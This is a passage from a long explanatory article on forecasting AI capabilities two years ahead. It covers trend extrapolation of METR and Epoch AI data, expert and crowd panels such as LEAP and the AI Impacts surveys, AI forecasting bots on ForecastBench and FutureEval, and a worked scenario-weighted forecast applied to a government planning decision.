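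No published extrapolation of this kind has yet been scored after two years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test periods lasted only two months, so they have little evidence of how the method performs over longer ones.

### When the slope changes

The case for extending simple trends is that they include every cause of progress without requiring the forecaster to identify any of them. Between March 2023 and February 2026, the best time horizon grew about 200-fold, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by that factor. Extending the long-run trend would have given a forecast six times too low, which is still useful to someone who wants to know whether AI systems will be able to do tasks that take minutes or hours.

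This method is weak because new training methods, money or AI's help with research can change the slope, and the change is slow to show up in the data. When o3 came out in April 2025, it was too far above METR's long-run trend line for chance alone to be a likely explanation (p = 0.006). According to METR's later figures, progress had by then been faster for about a year. A two-year forecast made just before the change would have had only about a year left.

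Always extending the most recent trend doesn't solve this. In November 2023 the latest measurements showed almost no progress since March, so a forecaster who relied on them would have predicted stagnation just before progress sped up.

A compromise is to assume a rate halfway between the long-run and recent ones. Averaging the number of doublings gives growth of about 58-fold in two years, close to the trend since 2023. If either of the original rates is right, this forecast will be off by a factor of five, whereas a forecast based on the wrong one would be off by a factor of 25. Todd's forecasts from early 2025 often fell about halfway between the two trends and were too low, but he says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected for this at the end of the year. He predicted that the time horizon at 80% success would reach six hours by the end of 2026, twice what most of the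 LEAP panel expected, and he considers this on track.

Whether the recent pace will last another two years is just as uncertain now. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. METR's tasks can't show whether this is happening, because they are now too easy to measure the leading models well. The Epoch index shows no slowdown up to September 2026, but a change that began in the summer would hardly be visible yet, since each model's score is uncertain by several points.

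## Expert panels, crowds and AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can't tell from a trend line whether its slope is about to change, so many people ask experts or crowds instead, and they can now ask AI systems too. Combining many forecasts usually works better than using one person's, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, and people who forecast AI have often shared one. AI systems now forecast ordinary events a few months ahead about as well as the best people do, but nobody has shown that these systems can forecast AI progress 18 months ahead. The few expert forecasts scored at that range were too low.

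### Why a median beats most of its members

Suppose five people forecast the best AI scores, in percent, on three benchmarks.

| | Law exam | Programming | Geometry | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 45 | 25 | 13.3 |
| Ben | 50 | 65 | 45 | 10.0 |
| Carla | 65 | 30 | 50 | 11.7 |
| Dev | 45 | 60 | 30 | 11.7 |
| Eva | 70 | 40 | 60 | 13.3 |
| Median | 65 | 45 | 45 | 5.0 |
| Outcome | 60 | 50 | 40 | – |

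The median's average error is half that of Ben, the best individual. The median is Carla's forecast for the law exam, Ann's for programming and Ben's for geometry. All three make bigger mistakes on other benchmarks, in different directions, and the median leaves those out.

Now suppose that a training method nobody foresaw raises all three outcomes by 25 points. The median's average error jumps from 5 to 23 points, and both Ben and Eva beat it. Asking more people would hardly help. If forecasters share an error of typical size $s$, and each also has a personal error of typical size $\sigma$, the average of $n$ forecasts has a typical error of

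$$\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

Averaging forecasts reduces the errors that differ between forecasters, but not the errors they share. If forecasters share an error of 15 points and each has an independent error of 20, one forecaster typically misses by 25 points, the average of ten by 16, and the average of a thousand by 15. In 2022, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even after pooling their forecasts, together giving AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

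Adding weak forecasters can also make a group's forecasts worse. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI forecasting systems, or bots, compete with each other and with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below them.

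A less accurate forecaster can improve a group's forecast if its errors differ from those of the other members. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that its developers tested on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but its forecasts and the market's combined were more accurate than the market's alone.

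A panel's median forecast can also hide disagreement. If half the members give an event a 10% chance and the other half give it 90%, the median is 50%, which no member believes. Anyone who uses a panel's forecast should therefore look at how widely its members' answers vary.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at five leading companies), 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

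Each monthly wave has a theme, such as scientific research or the spread of AI into workplaces. Panellists forecast a quantity by giving a range of possible values with probabilities. If an event has no fixed date, they give the years by which it has a given chance of happening. They also explain their reasoning, and the explanations from the first three waves came to 1.7 million words.

In the fourth wave, from late 2025, panellists forecast when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each first report a value of $10 billion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The median expert also forecast that the capacity of the world's largest data centres would be 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, within the range of 62 to 108 that the International Energy Agency had projected.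 If many panellists started from that projection, their forecasts will share its errors.

The experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. When the institute compared the professions in pairs on questions about AI progress in the first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. Adding economists to a panel of computer scientists may therefore bring less independence than hoped. The public differed more from the experts, expecting less progress in 71% of cases and more in 21%.

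### A disputed question about 2030

One LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported in November 2025 that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Critics soon raised two objections.

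One criticism was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had no scenario that described their view. A researcher at the institute replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" included anything slower. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

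The more serious objection was that respondents had predicted what share of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so their percentages were not probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose Ann is certain that progress will be borderline and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of an unmistakable leap that the whole panel would call rapid, and that otherwise nobody would call progress rapid. Both could answer 23%, though only Ben thinks such a leap is possible.

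By 2 December the institute had reworded its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researcher defended the question itself, because the institute can count votes and reward accurate forecasts even when no objective test can settle which scenario came true. That is a reasonable way to ask about something vague, but it would be misleading to quote the result as a probability. The dispute does not affect most LEAP questions, which have ordinary resolution criteria.

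### Dates that depend on the wording

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. It asked others about a list of occupations and then about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median answer for full automation was 2138.

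An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that most respondents had no settled view and made up a date on the spot, so small changes in wording affected their answers. The 2023 survey found a similar gap of 69 years between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

The answer format also affects forecasts. In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percent. The median was one in 15 million when respondents answered in the form "one in X" and saw the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning. A difference this large probably arises only with very small probabilities, but it shows that answers in a single format can be a poor guide to what people believe.

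AI Impacts repeated its survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and 740 researchers, most of them new. Several of the 32 milestones in the survey had already happened. The table uses the dates that Alexander and two other judges settled on.

| Milestone | Reached | Median forecast, 2016 | Median forecast, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
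| Write a simple sorting program | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

When a question asked about something AI could already do, respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood it. But this can't explain their answers on five milestones that they expected to take between four and ten years, and that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey.

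Alexander thinks respondents chose a number of years that sounded right instead of a date. If "hard but not impossible" sounds like six years away, a person will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The median forecast moved three years later between the surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. The 2016 panel's good record may therefore be partly due to luck, since the number of years its members usually chose happened to fit what came next.

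The 2022 panel was also overconfident. Eight milestones came earlier than the respondents' 90% ranges allowed. The respondents had given each less than a 10% chance of coming that early, so a calibrated panel would have had at most about three such misses. Alexander also notes that nine milestones came early and none late, but this is much weaker evidence, because he was writing in 2023, before the earliest of the panel's median dates, when no milestone could yet have been late.

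Some forecasters were not overconfident, however. By 2023, only one result had fallen outside the 2016 panel's 90% ranges, and the AI Digest respondents' ranges were well calibrated.

Crowds of practised forecasters have also had trouble predicting distant AI dates. On Metaculus, the predicted date for a fairly undemanding form of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, drifted later by many years, then fell sharply again in April 2022. Alexander found little justification for the drift to later dates.

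He also cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, but their advantage on the AI questions was about 70% as large as on all questions. The AI questions may have been harder.

### Accuracy at longer lead times

The best evidence on how accuracy falls with lead time covers less than a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead predicted which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The superforecasters' advantage was therefore about eight months of lead time, but the questions were mostly about world politics.

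There is very little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts over longer periods. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined past forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to check and few came with probabilities.

The main exception is a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. A post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, calls this study the only bright spot in research on long-term forecasts.

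The study gives little guidance about AI, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change, and AI benchmark scores change quickly.

### AI systems that forecast

A forecasting bot typically divides a question into smaller ones, searches the web, asks several language models for probabilities and combines them. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that such a system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

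The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a computer program generates the rest from databases of information such as share prices and economic statistics. The AI systems answer before anyone knows the outcomes.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best one, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but does not prove it.

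Two months later a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest open to people and AI systems, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches.

The FutureEval tournaments are a stricter test because they compare bots with professionals who have strong records. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professional team gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team averaged −20, which corresponds to giving the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. It averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, the latter corresponding to about 0.3% less. Both 2026 gaps are too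 small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, from October 2025, extended the trend on ForecastBench and projected that AI would reach that level in November 2026.

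The LEAP panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. In results published in February 2026, the median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. These forecasts may not have failed yet, because parity falls short of a clear win, but a straight-line extrapolation looks more accurate than the panel.

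### Doubts about the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, the company points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

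Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. It also cited earlier FutureEval results, in which professionals beat bots by a large margin. The spring and summer 2026 results, published later, do not support that argument.

It is also unclear whether the AI systems are forecasting or copying the market price. On market questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would do by repeating that price.

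| Forecaster, market questions | Score (always answering 50% scores 50) |
|---|---|
| Typical run of the institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the few that would beat it by luck among so many entries. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and only 57 of their market questions had settled by August 2026. Their comparison with Cassi AI's system therefore depends on few questions, and a good forecast was already available for most of them.

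This matters for forecasts of AI capabilities two years ahead because such questions often have no active market. Without a market price, the institute's test models scored barely better than a coin toss. They also had no access to news, so a bot that can search the web should do considerably better.

The tests also cover short periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* observes that the settled questions are mostly those with the shortest lead times. Developers can avoid the wait by back-testing a model on past questions, but the model may have learned the outcome in training, and a web search limited to earlier dates can return a page that someone updated afterwards. The AIA Forecaster's developers, who reported that it matched superforecasters in such a test, found leaks in 1.65% of their search results.

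Leaks are a particular problem for tests of long-range forecasts. To back-test a two-year forecast due in October 2026, a developer would need a model trained on no information from after October 2024. Such a model would be far weaker than current ones, so its accuracy would be little evidence of how well today's systems can forecast 2028.

### AI systems as forecasters of AI

People planning for 2028 often need conditional forecasts, such as how capable AI will be if governments require licences for large training runs. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

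Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a system predicts that OpenAI's models will be unusually capable in 2028 if the company pauses training in 2027. This could be true because unexpectedly capable models would make a pause more likely, even though the pause would slow progress. The institute is studying such cases with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with one thing changed.

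AI systems also seem to make people's main error in forecasting AI, which is to underestimate progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have done this every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September.

Some experts consider this a single correlated mistake that began in 2022 and expect future forecasts to be less biased. Others suspect the forecasting method itself, because good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. That works well for elections but may fail when a technology improves quickly. Metaculus tells its bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The record so far is consistent with both explanations.

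Combining several bots may not help much, because they depend on the same few language models. After the spring 2026 tournament, the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey all said they used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. If those models underestimate AI, most of the bots will too. The institute's experts also told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to adopt the view of people who expect very fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that view implies.

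No one has yet shown that an AI system can forecast AI progress 18 months or more ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage over periods of years, though nobody has tested this rigorously. The first LEAP forecasts that can be checked after about 18 months are its earliest ones for the end of 2026. The AI systems that reached parity in July 2026 cannot be checked over 18 months until January 2028, by which time their developers will probably have replaced them.

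## How to make and use a calibrated forecast for two years ahead

A two-year forecast needs a precise question and a few scenarios for how fast progress might go, each with a probability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a good example because the index has room to rise and several years of history. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra held the record with 167. From there, a forecaster could reasonably have given a median of 197 for September 2028, with an 80% interval from 183 to 227. By December, a new record had raised that median to 204.

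### Writing the question

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, already has a similar question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* It settles on the highest score that Epoch AI reports by 31 December. If Epoch AI changes its method, the new official scores count. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person who settles the market may adjust them or call the question ambiguous.

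Such a clause is necessary because Epoch AI's published scores can change. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI began calculating the index with a Bayesian model in November 2026. Scores for the stronger models moved by only about a point on average. But Epoch AI's score for Astra has ranged from 166, in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, to 169, in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That difference equals more than two months of progress at the recent pace.

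Manifold's rule leaves the hardest decision to one person's judgement. A stricter version for 2028 might read as follows.

1. The answer is the highest score shown on Epoch AI's official page (*Epoch Capabilities Index*) on 31 October 2028, for any model that the public could use by 30 September 2028. The extra month allows for testing, since Epoch AI includes a model only after it has results on at least four benchmarks.
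2. If the scale has changed, the person settling the question converts the new scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, as they do now.
3. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing, the last record counts if it is less than three months old. Otherwise the question is void.

### Three cases and their weights

The trend case continues the recent pace of about 15 points a year, which adds 30 points in two years and gives 197. In the slower case, progress returns to its pre-April 2024 pace of about 8 points a year and reaches 183. The faster case doubles the recent pace to 30 points a year and reaches 227.

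Epoch AI's dated scores show how unusual each case would be. The record rose by 16 points between March 2023 and March 2025, as in the slower case. It rose by 32 points between March 2024 and March 2026, slightly more than in the trend case. The faster case requires a gain of 60 points, far more than the record has risen in any two-year period.

Suppose the forecaster gives the slower case a weight of 20%, the trend 60% and the faster case 20%. These weights reflect the forecaster's judgment that the trend will probably hold, and that a slowdown and a doubling are about equally likely.

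Each case also needs a spread. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the pace at 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Over two years, that is an uncertainty of about 5 points either way. The starting and ending scores are each uncertain by about 3 points, and the record rises in jumps, so it matters whether a company releases a model just before or just after the deadline. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points covers these uncertainties fairly well for the slower and trend cases. The faster case needs a standard deviation of about 10 points, because nobody has observed such a pace, and 25 or 35 points a year would fit that case as well as 30.

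The median is the score with half the total probability below it. That score is 197, because nearly all of the slower case's 20% and half of the trend's 60% lie below it. The 80% interval starts at the score with 10% of the probability below it. That 10% is half of the slower case's weight, so the interval starts at the middle of that case, 183. By the same reasoning, it ends at 227.

| Weights: slower, trend, faster | Median | 80% interval |
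|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 197 | 191–203 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 197 | 183–227 |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 193 | 180–209 |
| 10%, 50%, 40% | 201 | 188–234 |

The median hardly depends on the weights, but the upper end of the interval varies by 31 points. Two people who disagree about whether AI research is about to speed up may therefore give almost the same best guess but very different upper ends for their intervals.

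The upper end falls as far as 209 in the third row partly because three cases represent the possible outcomes only crudely. They give little probability to values between about 210 and 215, although a pace of 22 points a year would produce a value in that range. A forecaster who cares about that range should add a fourth case.

### Intervals from past errors

The standard deviations and weights depend partly on judgement, so the forecaster compares the interval with the size of past errors. For each earlier forecast with a similar lead time, the forecaster divides the actual gain by the forecast gain. A ratio of 2 means progress was twice as fast as forecast.

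The first four rows below extrapolate Epoch AI's scores at the older pace of 8 points a year. The last two use the back-tests of METR's time horizon, measured in doublings.

| Forecast made from | Lead time | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, March 2023 | 24 months | 16 points | 16.5 points | 1.0 |
| Index, September 2023 | 24 months | 16 points | 24 points | 1.5 |
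| Index, March 2024 | 24 months | 16 points | 32 points | 2.0 |
| Index, September 2024 | 24 months | 16 points | 30 points | 1.9 |
| Time horizon, March 2023 | 35 months | 4.8 doublings | 7.7 doublings | 1.6 |
| Time horizon, November 2023 | 27 months | 3.2 doublings | 7.6 doublings | 2.4 |

The typical error is a factor of about 1.8, calculated from the root mean square of the ratios' logarithms. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an 80% interval for the gain runs from the forecast divided by 2.1 to the forecast multiplied by 2.1. For the trend's gain of 30 points, this gives 181 to 230, almost the same as the interval from the three cases. The agreement gives only limited support, because the slower and trend cases come from the same history.

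These six ratios are also far from independent, because the periods overlap and the speed-up of 2024 raised nearly all of them. If they contain only as much information as two independent cases, the standard correction for small samples (Student's *t*) increases the factor from 2.1 to 3.0, and the interval becomes 177 to 257. Nobody knows exactly how many independent cases there are, so a forecaster can defend any factor between 2.1 and 3.0.

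Although all the ratios are at least 1, it is safer to use the past errors to set the width of the interval than to raise the central forecast. Multiplying the trend's gain by the average ratio of about 1.7 would give a median near 217. But the current pace of 15 points already includes the speed-up that caused most of those errors, so the higher median would assume a second speed-up of the same size. Evidence about a new speed-up is better used to change the weight of the faster case.

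An interval for a two-year forecast will be too narrow if it is based on errors from shorter lead times. For the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, which were forecast about a year ahead, the ratios were 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7. The typical error was a factor of 1.4, which would give an interval of only 187 to 211 for the index in 2028.

Forecasters who have given many intervals can also check how often these contained the outcome. According to Epoch AI, only 58% of the survey's 80% intervals for AI companies' revenue contained it. If errors follow a bell curve around the forecast, such intervals would need to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain 80% of outcomes. But the revenue forecasts were mostly too low, so raising them would have been better than widening the intervals equally in both directions.

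### Updating after a new record

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but call it "just one data point".

Bayes' rule shows how much one data point should change the forecast. Fable 5.2 came 67 days after Astra, whose score by then was 169. Over those 67 days, the record should have risen to about 170.5 in the slower case, 172 in the trend case and 174.5 in the faster case. If scores typically differ from such expectations by 3 points, Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about 1.3 times as likely in the faster case as in the trend case, and about twice as likely as in the slower one. Multiplying each case's weight by the likelihood of that score, then rescaling the weights to total 100%, moves the slower case from 20% to 13%, the trend case from 60% to 61% and the faster case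 from 20% to 26%.

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also favours the faster case, but some of the evidence for it overlaps with the new record. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi explains that Fable 5.2 is a variant of one of the models METR had examined, and METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the same index. Giving both the finding and the record full weight would count one jump twice. METR's interviews and internal data add some further evidence, so weights of 10%, 60% and 30% seem reasonable.

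The end of September 2028 is almost 23 months after 9 November. From a starting point of 174, the three cases now give 189, 202 and 231. With the new weights, the median is 204 and the 80% interval runs from 193 to 235. Of the 7-point rise in the median, about 2 points come from Astra's revised score, 3 from Fable 5.2's lead over the trend and 2 from the new weights.

There is no sign in a second index that another company has already overtaken Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, second to Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

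### Evidence to watch until May 2027

By 31 May 2027 the record should reach about 178 in the slower case, 182 in the trend case and 191 in the faster one. The slower and trend cases will be hard to tell apart because the difference between them is only slightly larger than the typical error. A continued doubling would be easier to recognise.

If the record is 187 by then, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the faster case from 30% to about 45%. If it is 178, the slower case rises from 10% to nearly 30%, and the faster case falls almost to zero. That would be too low, since a slow winter doesn't rule out a new training method in 2028. The forecaster should keep at least 5–10% on the faster case until much more of the period has passed.

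| Evidence | Favours the slower case | Favours the faster case |
|---|---|---|
| Best index score by the end of May | 178 or lower | 187 or higher |
| New AI computing capacity, so far growing 2.5-fold a year | Growth clearly below twofold | Growth back above threefold |
| Independent estimates of how much AI speeds up research | Below 1.3 times | Above 2 times at several companies |
| Pauses in training | More companies join, for months | Companies end them early |

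The figure for computing capacity comes from Bogaart and colleagues, who report that growth was about sixfold in 2023. They saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between generations of chips.

OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time, and proposed that companies could use this measure to help pace development (thezvi, in *AI #197*). Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and a base model is one that has not yet been trained further for particular uses. If other companies publish the same figures, forecasters will be able to see whether faster progress on the index comes from better text prediction or from the later stages of training.

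Other news should change the weights very little. The stock market fell sharply in November (thezvi, *AI #196*), but even if investment falls, companies will go on installing chips they have already ordered. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), but the threshold describes what the model can do, which is only indirect evidence about how fast the next models will arrive.

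### Recording, updating and scoring

The forecaster should write down the date, the starting score, the weights and the reason for each weight, and never change that record, because people easily misremember what they expected once they know the outcome. The reasons belong in the record because a forecast can be right for the wrong reasons. If the pace falls to 8 points a year in 2027 and jumps to 24 in 2028, the score will end up close to the trend forecast, although the forecast's assumption about the pace was wrong in both years.

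Updating the forecast on a fixed schedule, such as the first day of each quarter, stops the forecaster from reacting to every announcement or neglecting the question for a year. Updates should usually be small. Between March and April 2026, Manifold traders raised their median for the end-of-2026 record from about 172 to about 174, and the record reached 174 in November.

Each update is a new forecast with a shorter lead time, so the forecaster should score it separately. A forecast revised in August 2028 will probably be very accurate, but it won't show whether the same person could forecast two years ahead in 2026.

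When the question resolves, the scorer compares the forecast with both baselines. For the December forecast, the no-change baseline gives 174 and the trend baseline gives 202. The table shows the continuous ranked probability score in index points, where lower is better.

| Record in September 2028 | No-change baseline | Trend baseline | Forecast with three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
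| 200 | 26 | 2 | 4 |
| 220 | 46 | 18 | 9 |

If the trend holds, simply extrapolating it scores better than the forecaster, who assigned some probability to outcomes that did not happen. Assigning that probability improves the forecaster's score when the pace changes.

Testing calibration takes many independent questions. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time. On five independent questions, the forecaster still has a one-in-three chance of getting at least four right and looking well calibrated. On 20, the chance of getting at least 16 right is about 5%. Twenty questions about benchmark scores would not be independent, because one new training method could raise all the scores. A better set would include questions about AI companies' revenue, chip supply, adoption by firms and new laws, with some due within six months so that the forecaster gets feedback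 sooner.

### A decision that holds in all three cases

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and warn against optimising plans around a single estimate. Military planners work this way when they prepare for an attack they think unlikely. An AI planner prepares for several possible futures and looks first for measures that are useful in all of them.

Suppose a government has to decide in December 2026 how to prepare for AI systems that could help attackers break into hospitals and power stations. It could wait until 2028, hire a small team now to test new models, or set up a full licensing scheme. The costs below are invented. They are in millions of euros and include spending and expected damage.

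| Option | Slower case | Trend case | Faster case | Average with weights of 10%, 60%, 30% | Average with weights of 40%, 50%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until 2028 | 0 | 60 | 300 | 126 | 60 |
| Hire a testing team now | 20 | 25 | 80 | 41 | 29 |
| Full licensing now | 120 | 100 | 90 | 99 | 107 |

The testing team has the lowest average cost with both sets of weights, and it costs at most €20 million more than the best option, whichever case comes true. The government can therefore choose it without deciding whether to give the faster case a weight of 10% or 30%.

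The figures for waiting and for licensing reflect two arguments that Sarma and colleagues present together. A country that prepares too late may face dangerous systems without safeguards, and everyone will see the failure. A country that regulates too early may burden start-ups more than large companies and discourage research, but these harms are harder to see because nobody can count products that were never built. Someone who thinks the harms of early regulation are small could reasonably change the last row of the table and reach a different answer. The forecast supplies the probabilities, but people still have to decide what they value and how much risk they accept.

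A high index score also doesn't directly predict attacks on hospitals. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into expected scores on particular benchmarks, but by 2028 the best models will probably score near the maximum on most current benchmarks. Tests on actual work are more informative. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had given six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could automate the organisation, and that the verdict was "not yet". The government's testing team could run a similar test with security tasks.

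### Conditional questions and triggers

A government can't tell from a forecast of what will happen whether its own actions would make a difference. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how AI capabilities would develop under different laws or investment plans.

The December forecast gives a 33% chance that the record will be at least 210 in September 2028. A conditional forecast could give the chance if the three leading developers agree by the end of 2027 to slow their training for at least six months. If the forecaster thinks the weights would then be 50%, 45% and 5%, the chance of reaching 210 falls to 7% and the median falls from 204 to 196.

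The forecaster can check whether such answers are consistent. If there is a 20% chance of an agreement, the chance of reaching 210 without one must be about 39%, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by probability, must average 33%. If no agreement happens, the question that assumes one is void and only the other is scored. The difference between 7% and 39% is not necessarily the effect of an agreement.

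Triggers link later evidence to decisions. Two examples from Sarma and colleagues are an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to reconsider plans that assume slow progress. The second needs a more exact definition, because Anthropic used its own categories and ratings to report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research.

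Sarma and colleagues warn against using such indicators to trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. A more realistic trigger would commit people to a meeting. For example, if the index record reaches 187 by the end of May 2027, the ministers responsible for the testing team could be required to review the team's budget within 30 days, but not to change it.

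The right trigger also depends on the policy. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems can do in tests before release, but can base help for workers on observed job losses and wages. Unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up, so they will help the first people affected only if governments create them before the losses begin.

### Whether the numbers are false precision

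Critics can fairly object that a median of 204 looks like a measurement but depends on weights someone made up. Nobody has enough experience of two-year AI forecasts to tell a 25% chance from a 30% one. Sarma and colleagues themselves rate predictions of specific dates for AGI as weak evidence, and cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. A number in a government briefing that omits its assumptions can also give a guess more authority than it deserves.

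The usual reply is that anyone who makes a decision already relies on probabilities, stated or not. Given the costs in the government's table, waiting until 2028 is better than hiring the team only if the slower case is at least 64% likely. A minister who refuses to guess and therefore waits is acting as though slow progress were that likely. Writing the number down lets colleagues see the assumption and challenge it. Saying that rapid progress "may" happen avoids the appearance of precision, but one reader may take it to mean 5% and another 50%.

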